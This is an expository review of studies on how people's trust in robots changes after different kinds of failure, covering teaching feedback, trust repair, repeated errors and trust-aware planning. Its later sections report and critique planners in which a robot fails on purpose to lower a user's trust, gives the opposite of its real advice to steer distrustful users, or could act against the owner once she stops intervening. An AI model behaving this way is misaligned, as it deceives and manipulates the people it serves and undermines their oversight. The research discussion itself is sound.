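A failure also changes what the person teaches next. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people six videos of a robot arm making a salad, each about 20 seconds long. In two, the arm correctly added lettuce or tomatoes. In the other four, it poured dishwasher pods into the bowl, poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the cup of tomatoes, or spilled onions outside the bowl. Participants rated each performance from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor). Among the errors, the pods got the worst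 average rating, 4.34, and the spilled onions got the mildest, 3.76.

Participants gave feedback on every video and marked the part their feedback applied to. One group of 32 used a fixed set of buttons, with which they could rate the robot as good or bad or give it one of seven instructions, such as "move to left" or "open gripper". A second group of 30 typed whatever they liked.

| Measure | Buttons | Typed feedback |
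|---|---|---|
| Part of the video marked | Shorter after errors (p < 0.001) | Shorter after errors (p = 0.043) |
| Detail of feedback | More instructions after errors (p < 0.001) | Longer text after errors (p < 0.001) |
| Time spent teaching | Longer after errors (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.672) |

With the buttons, people also tended to mark shorter parts of the video when they rated the error as more severe. The rank correlation was −0.287, which means that in a random pair of responses, leaving ties aside, the one with the higher severity rating has the shorter marked part about 64% of the time. The tests treated all responses as independent, although each participant gave six sets of them, so the p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are.

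A robot can use this extra detail if it can represent the problem. A choice between "good" and "bad" carries at most 1 bit of information, while a choice among seven instructions carries up to 2.8 bits. When the arm failed to grip the tomatoes, the instruction "close gripper", attached to the right second of the video, gave the robot almost all the information it needed.

Participants used "bad" more often for the dishwasher pod error than for the other three errors, even though they considered it the most severe. One participant, who had tried to teach through movements in the other videos, saw that no series of movements would teach the robot what is edible. The participant explained that "it is not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". This is as close as the experiment comes to a person recognizing a missing feature. The researchers had recorded the error deliberately, so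 the robot hadn't misjudged anything, but the participant's reasoning shows that an ordinary user can sometimes tell a missing concept from a clumsy movement.

A robot that recognizes the problem still lacks the feature. In an invented example, the pods are in the left cup, and a salad robot can measure which cup it picks up and how it moves, but it has no feature for whether something is edible.

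| Feedback | What the robot can learn from it | After the cups change places |
|---|---|---|
| "Move to right" | Take the cup on the right | It may pour in the pods |
| "Bad" | Avoid the cup on the left | It may refuse the lettuce |
| "Dishwasher pods do not belong in this salad" | Nothing, unless it can interpret the sentence and detect pods | It depends on whether it can now detect pods |

In the first two rows, the feedback leads to unintended learning, and a more upset teacher may cause more of it. Participants could give up to five pieces of feedback per video and could repeat one for emphasis. If a robot lowered its score for the left cup by the same amount after each complaint, five complaints about the pods would change the wrong weight five times as much as one. Huang and colleagues didn't observe this because participants watched recordings of a robot, which didn't learn from their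 feedback.

A participant who was free to type wrote the sentence in the last row. Huang and colleagues cite it as an example of incomplete feedback because it identifies the error without explaining how to fix it. That criticism makes sense for a dropped cup, but for a missing feature, the sentence names what the robot failed to consider, which is the most useful thing a teacher could provide. The participant could not have expressed this with any combination of the buttons. Participants also found typed feedback more expressive than the buttons (p = 0.011), and the difference in ease of use wasn't significant.

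Language can mislead a robot in other ways. After the arm missed the tomatoes, one participant wrote "you'll get it next time", and a robot that mistook this encouragement for approval would learn to repeat the mistake. Another participant saw a video of the robot adding the lettuce correctly, which the researchers had classed as a success, but thought the robot should have started with the tomatoes. A robot with no feature for the order of ingredients could not have discovered that this person was slightly dissatisfied.

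Trust also affects the feedback people give. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) reports that people decide whether to instruct a robot or evaluate it based on its recent performance, its overall progress and their emerging trust in it. A failure lowers trust, which changes how the person teaches and therefore what evidence the robot learns from. Most learning methods, however, assume that the same preference leads to the same kind of feedback whatever the person thinks of the robot.

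Similarly, the method that estimates β from a physical correction depends on people not wasting effort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) provides some support for a related assumption, since people who put more physical effort into their corrections also made more precise ones. But with an incompetent robot, this relationship was significantly weaker when the robot's motions were legible than when they were predictable (p = 0.0075). A legible motion makes the robot's goal obvious early on, while a predictable one follows the path an observer would expect. The right way to interpret a correction may therefore depend on how well the robot has been performing and how it moves. A robot that lacks a feature is likely to look incompetent to its owner, at least when the feature matters.

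### Three explanations for one failure

If a robot carries coffee over its owner's laptop again after she has taught it not to, she may decide that she taught it badly, that it can't learn this, or that it ignored her. Each explanation is a different reason for her to change how much she trusts it.

| Explanation | What she doubts | When it would be correct | What would happen if she taught it again |
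|---|---|---|---|
| "I taught it badly" | Her own skill | The robot learned the laptop feature from poor examples | Better examples would help |
| "It can't learn this" | The robot's ability | The robot has no laptop feature | It would fail again, and its behaviour might change elsewhere |
| "It ignored me" | The robot's benevolence | The robot registered her wishes but kept its own priorities | It would behave as before |

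The demonstration experiment measured the first kind of doubt directly, and Chi and Malle measured its counterpart, the credit people take for success. Neither experiment separated the second explanation from the third. Either could explain a lower score for trust in the robot, but users have reason to respond differently to each. An owner who thinks her robot can't learn about laptops might still use it in rooms without one, but if she thinks it disregards what she wants, she has reason to distrust it with everything.

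She could test the first explanation, that she taught the robot badly, by teaching it again. Suppose she first considers all three explanations equally likely. A more careful demonstration would fix the problem 70% of the time if she had taught it badly, but only 5% of the time under either of the other explanations. After one more failure, the probability that her teaching was to blame falls from 33% to 14%, and after a second it falls to 5%. The other two explanations are still equally likely, at about 48% each. To choose between them, she would have to notice whether the robot had changed anything in response, for example by carrying the cup lower or taking a longer way round.

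An owner who concludes after one failure that she is a bad teacher may give up, and then she never gets evidence that the failure wasn't her fault. Participants in the experiments kept teaching because that was what they had come to do, but an owner at home can stop using the robot.

The owner would sometimes be right to blame herself. People often find it hard to give demonstrations that a robot can learn from. In two experiments with 30 and 36 participants, guidance and feedback improved their teaching efficiency by roughly 169% to 180% compared with teaching unaided. Such help could greatly benefit an owner whose robot has learned the laptop feature badly. If the feature is missing, guidance might improve her demonstrations, but the robot still couldn't represent what she was trying to teach.

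Showing the teacher what the robot perceives could help her tell which of these problems she has. In an in-person experiment, 72 people taught three physical tasks to iCub, a humanoid robot. Those who could see the output of its vision system took more care to keep the objects in its view, and their robots made fewer perception errors and learned better. An owner who saw that her laptop was out of the picture would know why the robot kept crossing it. But a camera image contains far more than a robot's features do. If the laptop were in the picture, she would naturally assume that the robot was taking it into account. She might then go back to blaming her own demonstrations or decide that the robot didn't care.

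## Whether misread intentions cost more trust than clumsy execution

How an owner explains a failure depends partly on what it looked like. The psychologist James Reason's classification of human error includes slips (a right plan badly executed), mistakes (a wrong plan carried out) and lapses. A robot has a lapse when it starts with the right plan but loses it midway, perhaps freezing with the cup in the air.

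A feature mismatch leads to a mistake, which the robot may carry out smoothly, for example by moving the cup over the laptop without spilling. A missing feature may reduce trust less than clumsiness would if people forgive mistakes more readily than slips, but it may reduce trust more if they take a mistake as a sign that the robot doesn't care what they want. In the experiments on this question, researchers staged a failure and measured trust or perceived reliability afterwards. The results support the links from unwanted behaviour to explanation and trust, but none of the robots failed because they lacked a feature.

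### Betting on a robot after it fails

Violette and colleagues compared all three kinds of failure in their betting study. Each participant placed a bet, watched one video of a robot arm that was supposed to bin a water bottle, and bet again. An operator secretly steered the arm remotely to stage the failures.

On the researchers' scale from −5 to +5, moving from a fairly confident bet on the robot (+3) to an equally confident bet on the coin (−3) is a change of −6. They compared these changes rather than the raw scores, which accounts for people who liked or disliked robots from the start.

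| Video | What the arm did | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Failed to open its gripper and pushed the bottle | −3.40 |
| Lapse | Moved to the bottle, then froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Mistake (marker) | Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Mistake (stapler) | Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Mistake (thermos) | Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |
| No failure | Put the bottle in the bin | +1.31 |

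The evidence for this order is weak. A test of whether the five failures differed gave p = 0.034. Because the researchers had planned three tests, they corrected for the extra chances of a false positive, which doubled the p-value to 0.068, above their threshold of 0.05. Each average has a standard error of 0.8 to 0.9 points, so the 1.72-point gap between the slip and the marker has a standard error of about 1.2 and could easily be due to chance.

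The gap between the slip and the thermos error is larger, at 3.59 points, but the 42% of people who mistook the thermos error for a success may account for part of it. The researchers had planned only this mistake, and added the stapler and the marker when they saw how many people had misread it. If the 42% reacted as people did to a real success, with a gain of 1.31, the others must have averaged about −0.6, close to the result for the stapler. Misreading could therefore explain why the thermos error did no harm, but not why the reaction to the stapler was mild.

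Participants who had bet on the robot lost $2 when it put the thermos in the bin, so they knew before their next bet that the researchers counted this as a failure. Some of them apparently still trusted the robot.

Participants' written reasons fit the scores. Almost half of those who saw the slip (14 of 30) or the lapse (12 of 28) gave the failure as a reason to bet against the robot. Only 5 of 26 did so after the thermos video and 3 of 30 after the stapler video. One person who saw the stapler go into the bin wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." After the marker video, some participants suspected that the robot was disobedient rather than incapable.

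Participants also didn't always classify failures the way the researchers had. When asked whether the robot had difficulty physically moving the bottle, 29% gave an answer that didn't match their video's label, mostly because they saw physical trouble in a lapse or a mistake. An owner might likewise decide that an arm with no laptop feature is clumsy, and so expect a better gripper to help.

### Two successes later

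After the second bet, everyone watched the robot bin the bottle correctly twice. By then, although nobody had apologised or explained anything, 95% of participants were betting on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, and every group's average had risen above its starting level.

People whose first video had ended in failure still averaged 0.70 lower than those whose first video had ended in success (3.88 versus 4.58, p < 0.001). The success group includes people who saw the robot fail and then succeed within the same video. The whole gap may exist because the failure group had seen two successes instead of three, rather than because the failure did lasting damage. In support of this, people who saw a failure followed at once by a success reacted much like people who saw no failure at all (p = 0.543).

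One participant reasoned that after two good attempts "the error from the first attempt has been resolved." This is sensible if the error was a slip, since each good grasp is evidence that the gripper works, but it can be badly wrong if the error came from a missing feature. If the laptop is in another room for two days, the coffee robot makes two faultless deliveries without having learned anything, and its owner's confidence recovers even though the error can recur when the laptop returns.

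A robot in a video also has time to recover from a mistake, which an owner might not allow. Violette and colleagues point out that someone who sees a robot pick up a stapler may stop it before it gets to the bottle. Owners who correct an arm by pushing it step in at that point.

### An error or a choice

A bet on whether the robot will bin a bottle measures little besides belief in its ability. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) studied how a failure affects the other components of trust by varying the reason for the failure while keeping the harm the same. Their 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, played scouts in a simulated military mission. A partner, either a virtual soldier (for half of them) or a four-legged robot, led the way and warned of explosives. Partway through, a device exploded a few metres ahead, which was meant to startle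 the participants but hurt nobody.

In one mission, the partner then admitted to bad advice and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had picked the quickest route because time was short. Both explanations acknowledged that the participant had been in danger. Each participant played both missions, in varying order, and at three points rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5.

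| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, and ability fell furthest. When the partner blamed its sensor, all three rose again, and benevolence and integrity almost returned to their starting levels. When the partner said it had made a choice, ability partly recovered, integrity did not change, and benevolence fell by another half point (p = 0.002). The results were the same for human and robot partners.

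The two explanations differed mainly in their effect on perceived benevolence and integrity. Perceived ability ended at 3.0 after the error explanation and 2.8 after the choice explanation, while perceived benevolence ended at 3.8 and 2.7. The two studies therefore don't necessarily conflict. A mistake may do little damage to people's belief that a robot can do the job but considerable damage to their belief that it is on their side, and a bet on the robot's next attempt measures only the first belief.

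However, Kox and colleagues compared two causes of a bad plan, and neither is clumsy execution. A scout that misses an explosive and one that accepts the risk both follow a bad route correctly. The two causes correspond fairly well to the two kinds of mismatch. A robot with no laptop feature resembles the partner with the weak sensor, because its plan never accounted for the laptop. A robot with a weight mismatch resembles the partner that was in a hurry, because it accounted for the laptop but ranked a short path above it. If the result carries over, an owner who knows the true cause should lose trust in the robot's ability over a missing feature and in its benevolence over a wrong weight.

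An owner who doesn't know why the robot's arm moved near the laptop may well guess that the robot chose to move it there, particularly if she has already pushed the arm away several times.

The recovery in perceived ability after the error is somewhat worrying. After learning that the sensor was too weak to find explosives, participants rated the partner's ability 0.6 points higher than before the explanation, although nobody had repaired the sensor. The researchers had expected the admission to hinder recovery. They suggest that it worked as an apology, or that people blamed the sensor and not the partner. As one participant wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." An owner who thinks this way might forgive a robot for lacking a feature that represents laptops, but still leave her laptop in its path.

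Some of the recovery in trust might have happened without an explanation, since every partner gave one and participants answered the last questionnaire after more uneventful walking. This can't explain the difference between error and choice, because both missions followed the same schedule. The wording is a more serious problem. Only the error explanation included the phrase "I failed", so the experiment compared a confession with a justification as well as an error with a choice. The mission's aims also included speed, and the researchers acknowledge that professional soldiers might have accepted the choice more readily than students did.

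It is also unclear whether seeing the partner as less benevolent would change how much people rely on it. Participants had orders to stay close to their partner and could not refuse its advice. They liked the partner less after a choice than after an error (p < 0.001), but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly.

### Experiments that found no difference

Two laboratory studies with 160 people in total found no sign that the kind of error affects trust. Flook, Shrinah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, expected people to be more lenient towards technical failures than bad decisions, because technical failures seem easier to fix. This expectation is the opposite of the order in the betting study.

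In the first study, 100 people assembled a large toy from plastic parts while a robot told them what to do. For some, the robot knocked pieces off the table. For others, it gave a wrong instruction at the start that made the last step impossible. A further group saw no error. Afterwards people rated their trust from 0 to 10. Those who had seen an error trusted the robot less than those who hadn't (p = 0.03). A randomly chosen person from the error-free group had a 63% chance of reporting more trust than one who had seen an error. A person who had seen the robot knock pieces off the table had a 47% chance of reporting more trust than one given the wrong instruction, close to the 50% expected if the two errors affected trust equally (p = 0.63).

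With 33 people per type of error, the true value of that 47% could be anywhere from roughly 33% to 61%. The study therefore can't rule out a difference between types of error almost as large as the effect of failing at all.

The other study measured trust by distance. Sixty people saw a humanoid robot knock over a pile of objects, get the experimenter's gender wrong, or do neither. They then walked towards it until they no longer wanted to get closer. The type of error made no significant difference (p = 0.352), but people walked closer to a robot that had knocked things over than to one that had made no error. It seems unlikely that they trusted it more for this. Walking distance may be a poor measure of trust, in which case the null result is weak evidence about whether the type of error affects trust.

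Flook and colleagues doubt that their laboratory study could have detected a difference. At worst, participants had to undo a few steps of work on a toy, which the researchers describe as an annoyance, and many probably enjoyed meeting a robot whatever it did.

### What the error costs

The severity of an error's consequences may affect trust more than whether the robot misread an intention or executed a task clumsily. *The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the loss of trust depends on how severe an error's consequences are and when it happens. The group's later paper, *A matter of consequences*, reports two tests of this idea. In one, 154 people worked through an interactive storyboard about a home robot, and in the other, six people met a real robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors reduced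 trust more when their consequences were severe and when they came early. However, six people are too few to support firm conclusions, and the larger test used a story, so participants' own belongings were not at risk.

In one example from the group's storyboard work, a robot puts a phone in the toaster. The robot may have executed this mistake perfectly, but people would give it little credit for that. A slip that leaves a water bottle on a table is trivial by comparison. In the betting study, participants who had bet on the robot lost the same $2 for every failure, whether the robot left the bottle where it was or threw away somebody's thermos. The payment gave people a reason to take the bet seriously, but it removed the differences in consequences that an owner would care about.

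However, *Is it personal?* (Gideoni, Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2022) describes an experiment by van Waveren and colleagues in which failures lowered trust, but more severe failures didn't lower it significantly further. Van Waveren's group attributed this to their failures having no lasting effect, unlike putting a phone in a toaster.

### Skill on display, or nothing at stake

One possible explanation for the mild reaction to mistakes in the betting study is that people forgive a mistake that demonstrates skill. A robot that picks up the wrong object, such as a stapler, and drops it neatly into the bin has still shown that it can grasp, carry and release, and Violette and colleagues suggest that viewers give it partial credit for this. The marker, which was the wrong object and also went to the wrong place, lowered the score more than the stapler did, although the difference is well within chance.

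Partial credit for smooth handling doesn't by itself make a wrong choice less damaging to trust than a fumble, because the wrong choice is also evidence. In an invented example, a viewer thinks the robot picks the right object 80% of the time and handles objects well 80% of the time, so she expects it to succeed in 64% of tasks. She holds each belief as if she had seen four good attempts and one bad one. If the robot picks the right object but fumbles it, her estimates become 5/6 for choosing and 4/6 for handling, or 56% overall. If it wrongly picks the stapler but bins it smoothly, the two estimates swap, so even with full credit for its handling, her overall estimate again falls to 56%.

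The slip lowers her estimate more than the mistake does if she is surer of the robot's understanding than of its grip. Suppose her belief about its choices rests on the equivalent of 16 good attempts and 4 bad ones. The slip then lowers her estimate to 54%, while the mistake leaves it at 63%. Violette and colleagues wonder whether people assume that any robot can understand an instruction, now that language systems are so good. If so, people would trust a robot with a missing feature for far too long. Five mistakes in a row would lower this viewer's estimate only to 58%, because each one also raises her opinion of the robot's grip.

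The mistakes may have looked mild because the viewers had no preference at stake. They didn't own the thermos or need the stapler, and they wanted the bottle in the bin only because the researchers had told them that was the goal. An owner who saw the robot put her thermos in the bin might care less about how well it carried the thermos there.

Gideoni and colleagues came closest to testing this, with a robot that sorted laundry. In one experiment, 39 students brought clothes from home and the robot dropped an item on the floor or into a rubbish bin. On a scale from 5 to 25, trust fell by 4.75 points when the item was the participant's own and by 3.60 when it belonged to the laboratory. The difference is in the expected direction but isn't significant (p = 0.67). With about 15 people in each group, it would have had to be around 3 points to reach significance. The researchers also didn't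 assign people to the groups at random. Participants entered the "own clothes" group if they happened to put one of their garments among the first five.

Money had a clearer, though inconsistent, effect. Another 40 people received 140 shekels and paid for the robot's time while it failed in the same five ways, including slowing down, getting stuck and dropping a bottle.

| Payment at the end (shekels) | Average change in trust |
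|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 |
| 50 | −2.70 |
| 70 | −4.90 |
| 90 | −2.60 |

Five failures in a row barely changed trust when participants didn't have to pay for them. This supports the suspicion that experiments without stakes underestimate the harm. But only the 70-shekel group differed significantly from the group that didn't pay (p = 0.042), and trust did not fall most among the people who lost the most money. Gideoni and colleagues think the highest price may have seemed too unrealistic to take seriously. With ten people per group, this pattern could also be noise.

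In the third experiment, the robot spoke Hebrew and used the wrong grammatical gender for either the participant or an experimenter. Trust didn't change, probably because the vast majority of participants didn't notice the error.

None of these failures was a wrong plan that ignored a participant's request, so the laundry experiments suggest that stakes can matter but don't show that they matter more for mistakes than for slips. The danger was the same in both of Kox and colleagues' missions, so stakes alone can't explain why perceived benevolence recovered after one explanation and fell after the other. Participants also cared about why the partner had exposed them to the danger.

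### An experiment to separate the two readings

To separate the interpretations, a study would independently vary the kind of failure and whose preference the robot failed to match. Participants could teach a robot to clear a table and put a particular mug on a shelf. A randomly chosen half would use a mug they had brought from home and wanted to keep, while the rest would use the laboratory's mug and teach the robot the laboratory's rule about where it goes.

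The mug would then end up in the bin in one of two ways. In the slip, the robot would head for the shelf and lose its grip as it passed over the bin. In the mistake, it would carry the mug to the bin and place it there gently. The damage would be the same, so the two failures would be equally severe.

| Reading | The laboratory's mug | The participant's own mug |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes show skill | Mistake costs less than slip | Mistake still costs less |
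| Nothing was at stake | Mistake costs less than slip | The advantage disappears or reverses |

The researchers would need more than one measure, because each reading could be right about a different aspect of trust. A participant might bet that the robot's next attempt will succeed and still rate its benevolence poorly. The researchers should therefore ask each participant to place a bet, rate the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity separately, and decide whether to let it clear the remaining objects while she is out of the room.

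Such a study would have to be much larger than the three laundry experiments, the largest of which had 53 participants. In the betting study, the slip lowered the score by 2.73 points more than the stapler did. If that gap vanished when people owned the mug, and scores varied as much as they did online, researchers would need about 90 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If ownership only halved the gap, they would need four times as many.

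## Studies of repeated failures and long-term use

In the betting study, two successes restored most people's confidence, but an error caused by a missing feature can still recur after that. Suppose the coffee robot has a one-in-five chance of passing over the laptop on each delivery. A participant who watches three deliveries in a laboratory has a 51% chance of seeing no failure, while an owner who gets a delivery every day would see about six failures in a month. Whether the owner keeps the robot depends on how she reacts to the third or sixth failure, which an experiment with a single failure can't measure.

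### The same failure three times

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) compared a robot that kept failing in the same way with one that failed differently each time. Each of the 54 participants worked with a one-armed robot on six Tangram puzzles, in which seven flat pieces fit together into a figure. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it had picked the piece up. For 18 participants, the failure was the same every time, while the other 36 saw each of the three failures once.

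The researchers also varied how the robot reacted. An unaware robot carried on without comment. A partly aware one said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to fix anything that needed fixing. A fully aware one named the fault, apologised and, if a piece was missing or misplaced, corrected it. Every participant saw all three reactions.

Participants rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed on a seven-point scale. Average trust was 6.66 before any failure and 5.69 after the first. From then on, trust was slightly higher when the failures were all of one kind, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The abstract reports that trust fell less when one kind of failure was repeated, but this test doesn't support that claim. The groups differed significantly only in how intelligent they thought the robot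 was. After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds rated it as less intelligent (p < 0.05), but this difference had disappeared by the third failure.

The study could easily have missed a real effect on trust. Only six people saw the misplaced triangle three times, and that is the closest of the three failures to a feature mismatch. The robot also reacted differently from one failure to the next. For example, it might correct an error in the second puzzle and then not notice the same error in the fourth.

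Awareness had a clearer effect. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted a partly or fully aware robot more than an unaware one (p < 0.001), and the two aware versions didn't differ significantly. After a freeze, awareness made no significant difference. A robot with no laptop feature would normally be unaware, though one that estimated β from its owner's pushes could become partly aware. The experiment suggests that admitting to a possible problem could preserve some trust. However, the partly aware robot also apologised and asked for help, so any of the three might have caused the difference.

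Silence can also make people doubt themselves, as the teachers in earlier experiments did. One participant said the misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong".

### Living with a predictable error

Users may still find predictable errors easier to tolerate than unpredictable ones. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people can blame a repeated failure on one faulty part, whereas varied failures make the whole robot seem faulty. They also cite three studies from 2025 in which trust grew although the system remained imperfect. In one, people met a Nao robot with a constant error rate over several sessions. In another, professional dancers learned to anticipate a robot that had seemed unpredictable, and in the third, logistics staff learned to adjust an AI planning system's suggestions. Familiarity alone might have increased trust, so these studies don't show that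 predictability did.

Predictability changes how much work the robot causes. In an invented example, watching a delivery takes the owner 1 point of effort and prevents any damage, while dealing with an unwatched failure takes 10. If one delivery in five fails at random, leaving the robot alone takes an average of 2 points per delivery, so she should watch every delivery, which takes 1 point each. If she knows which delivery will fail, she can watch only that one, and her average effort falls to 0.2 points. The Beta trust model would give the random and predictable robots the same long-run trust, because it counts failures whether or not anyone could have predicted them.

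But the owner has to discover the rule first. The coffee robot fails when the laptop is away from her, but she might suspect the cup or the time of day instead. If the robot keeps learning from her corrections, the rule also changes. In the six-delivery example, her corrections made the robot fail with the laptop in one position, then the other, then the first again, so one missing feature could look to her like several unrelated faults.

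Once the user works around the problem by always putting the laptop away, the robot also stops getting corrections that could reveal the missing feature. A guest who leaves a laptop on the table doesn't know about this workaround and has no reason to expect trouble.

### A second chance and a third

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) examined how much people trust a robot and, as a separate question, how many failures they will accept. Thirty university students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. In one, it fetched blocks for a foam wall, and in the other, it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust from 0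 to 100 after each event and again after a short pause for reflection. Their average rating before either task was 65.3.

| Moment | Fetching blocks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In both tasks, a single failure pushed trust below its starting level, even though the robot had succeeded just before. Participants then regained 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Their ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was recovered more than their ratings of its competence. Every participant got the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without it.

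After one failure, 90% of participants said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, compared with 63% after two. Some of those who refused pointed out that the robot had made two errors in two simple tasks. Average trust differed by only about four points between the end of the first task and the end of the second, so a trust score can stay fairly stable while many users become unwilling to give the robot another chance.

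If the same proportion of the remaining users gave up after each further failure, about 22% would be left after five. The coffee robot would reach five failures in less than a month. The 22% estimate is probably too low, because the people who stay are likely to be the patient ones. On the other hand, saying yes had no consequences for these students, and their own belongings weren't at risk.

The two failures also occurred in different tasks, so the study doesn't show how people react when the same failure happens again. The table doesn't show whether a second failure damages trust more than a first, either. Naderi and colleagues say they randomised the order of the tasks, but they present the results as though everyone had started with fetching.

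### Robots that count interruptions

A robot could try to notice that it is losing its user and change its behaviour in time. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation* (2014), designed a method for doing this without asking the user anything. They call the estimate inverse trust because the robot estimates someone else's trust in it:

trust = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

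Each s is +1 if the robot completed a command and −1 if the operator interrupted it. Each w is a weight between 0 and 1, so that interrupting the robot for injuring someone can count more than interrupting it for being slow. If the total reaches +5, the robot keeps its current behaviour for that task. If it falls to −5, the robot tries another behaviour, starting from whichever rejected behaviour lasted longest.

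The researchers tested this on a simulated vehicle that could vary its speed and its distance from obstacles, with 20 settings for each. Three simulated operators cared about speed, safety or both. The vehicle found acceptable settings for all of them, but it tried an average of 27 combinations for the operator who cared about both. Rejecting a combination takes at least five interruptions, so this operator would have had to interrupt the vehicle at least 130 times. Floyd and colleagues concede that a real person would be unlikely to keep using the robot for that long.

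The method adapts to preferences without knowing why the operator interrupted, which seems helpful when a feature is missing. However, it can only search the settings it has. If the operator objected to the vehicle's noise outside people's homes, changing speed might help by accident, but the vehicle couldn't learn to be quiet only near homes.

An infrequent failure might not trigger a search. Suppose the coffee robot used this method with every weight set to 1, and its owner interrupted only every fifth delivery. The total would rise to 4, drop to 3 on the fifth delivery and reach 5 on the seventh. The robot would then settle on its current behaviour and keep crossing the laptop on every fifth delivery.

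### Failing on purpose

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a robot that considers how its actions will affect the user's trust when it plans. Because the robot can't observe trust directly, it uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning when something important is hidden. It estimates the probability of each trust level on a scale from 1 to 7, and updates these probabilities based on whether the user intervenes and whether the robot succeeds. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of the task.

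The task was to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Moving the glass earned 3 points and breaking it lost 9, while dropping a bottle carried no penalty. A robot that didn't account for trust went for the glass first, and people often stopped it. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. This reduced interventions over the glass by 31% in an online experiment with 201 people and by 71% in an experiment with 20 people and a real robot. The teams also earned more points in both experiments (p = 0.006 and p = 0.004). These results support the link from trust to reliance, but they don't show what happens after a failure, because the robot always succeeded.

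The researchers then computed what the robot should do if it dropped the glass 90% of the time. The robot starts with the can to find out how much the user trusts it. If she lets it go ahead, it fails with the bottles on purpose so that she trusts it less and takes the glass herself.

Failing with the bottles on purpose can increase the robot's total reward by making the user more likely to take the glass. Letting the robot try the glass is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, while an intervention is worth 0. For this test, the researchers had cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3, so a robot that fails with all three loses 0.9 points. Ignoring any effect on the can, the robot makes up for this loss if the user becomes at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass (0.9 ÷ 7.8). At the original reward, the increase would have to be 38 percentage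 points. In 10,000 simulated runs, this robot scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. No human participant worked with a robot that failed on purpose.

The researchers set the rewards by hand and acknowledge that this may be difficult in practice. If the rewards left out a feature that matters to the user, the method would work against the user's preferences. If the coffee robot planned this way, it would treat its owner's interventions near the laptop as undeserved distrust, because its reward function rates the route over the laptop highly. It might start with deliveries she wouldn't object to, then carry coffee over the laptop once she had stopped intervening.

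### Calibration or manipulation

Even when the rewards are right, a robot that drops bottles on purpose leads its user to believe, wrongly, that it can't carry them. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a related problem as manipulation. They simulated a robot that advises someone whether to wear protective gear when searching a site. If the robot assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it said, it gave her the opposite of its real advice. It also acted to lower her trust further, because someone who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as someone who obeys. Guo and colleagues warn that this could eventually lead people to stop using the robot.

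Their remedy is to give the robot an extra reward for actions that gain trust, and to shrink that reward as the mission goes on. This corrected most of the manipulation, but not at the last site, where there was no future trust to protect. When trust started low and the robot was accurate, the remedy worsened the average score from −768 to −833 if people really did the opposite of what the robot recommended. If they ignored the robot and decided for themselves, it improved the score from −809 to −763. A robot built on the assumption that people would decide for themselves didn't manipulate them even without the remedy.

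That remedy doesn't resolve the wine glass case, where the robot fails on purpose to lower the trust of a user who trusts it too much. *Trust-Aware Decision Making* justifies these failures as calibration. The robot and the user have the same goal, the failures prevent a broken glass, and the arm can't tell her that it is likely to drop one. This justification is weaker for a household robot with a speaker or a screen, which could warn its user. The plan also assumes that people won't expect the robot to deceive them, which may stop being true once an owner learns about the deliberate failures.

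Floyd and colleagues suggest a more open way to deal with excessive trust. The robot would occasionally behave badly as a test and, if the operator didn't interrupt, tell them they were trusting it too much. This still involves some risk, but it doesn't leave the operator with a false belief about what the robot can do.

### Six months at home

Home studies can record whether people actually stop using a robot, not just whether they say they would. For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017) placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and used questionnaires and interviews to find out why people refused or abandoned them. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to accept it at first, and has to serve a relevant function for them to keep using it in the longer term.

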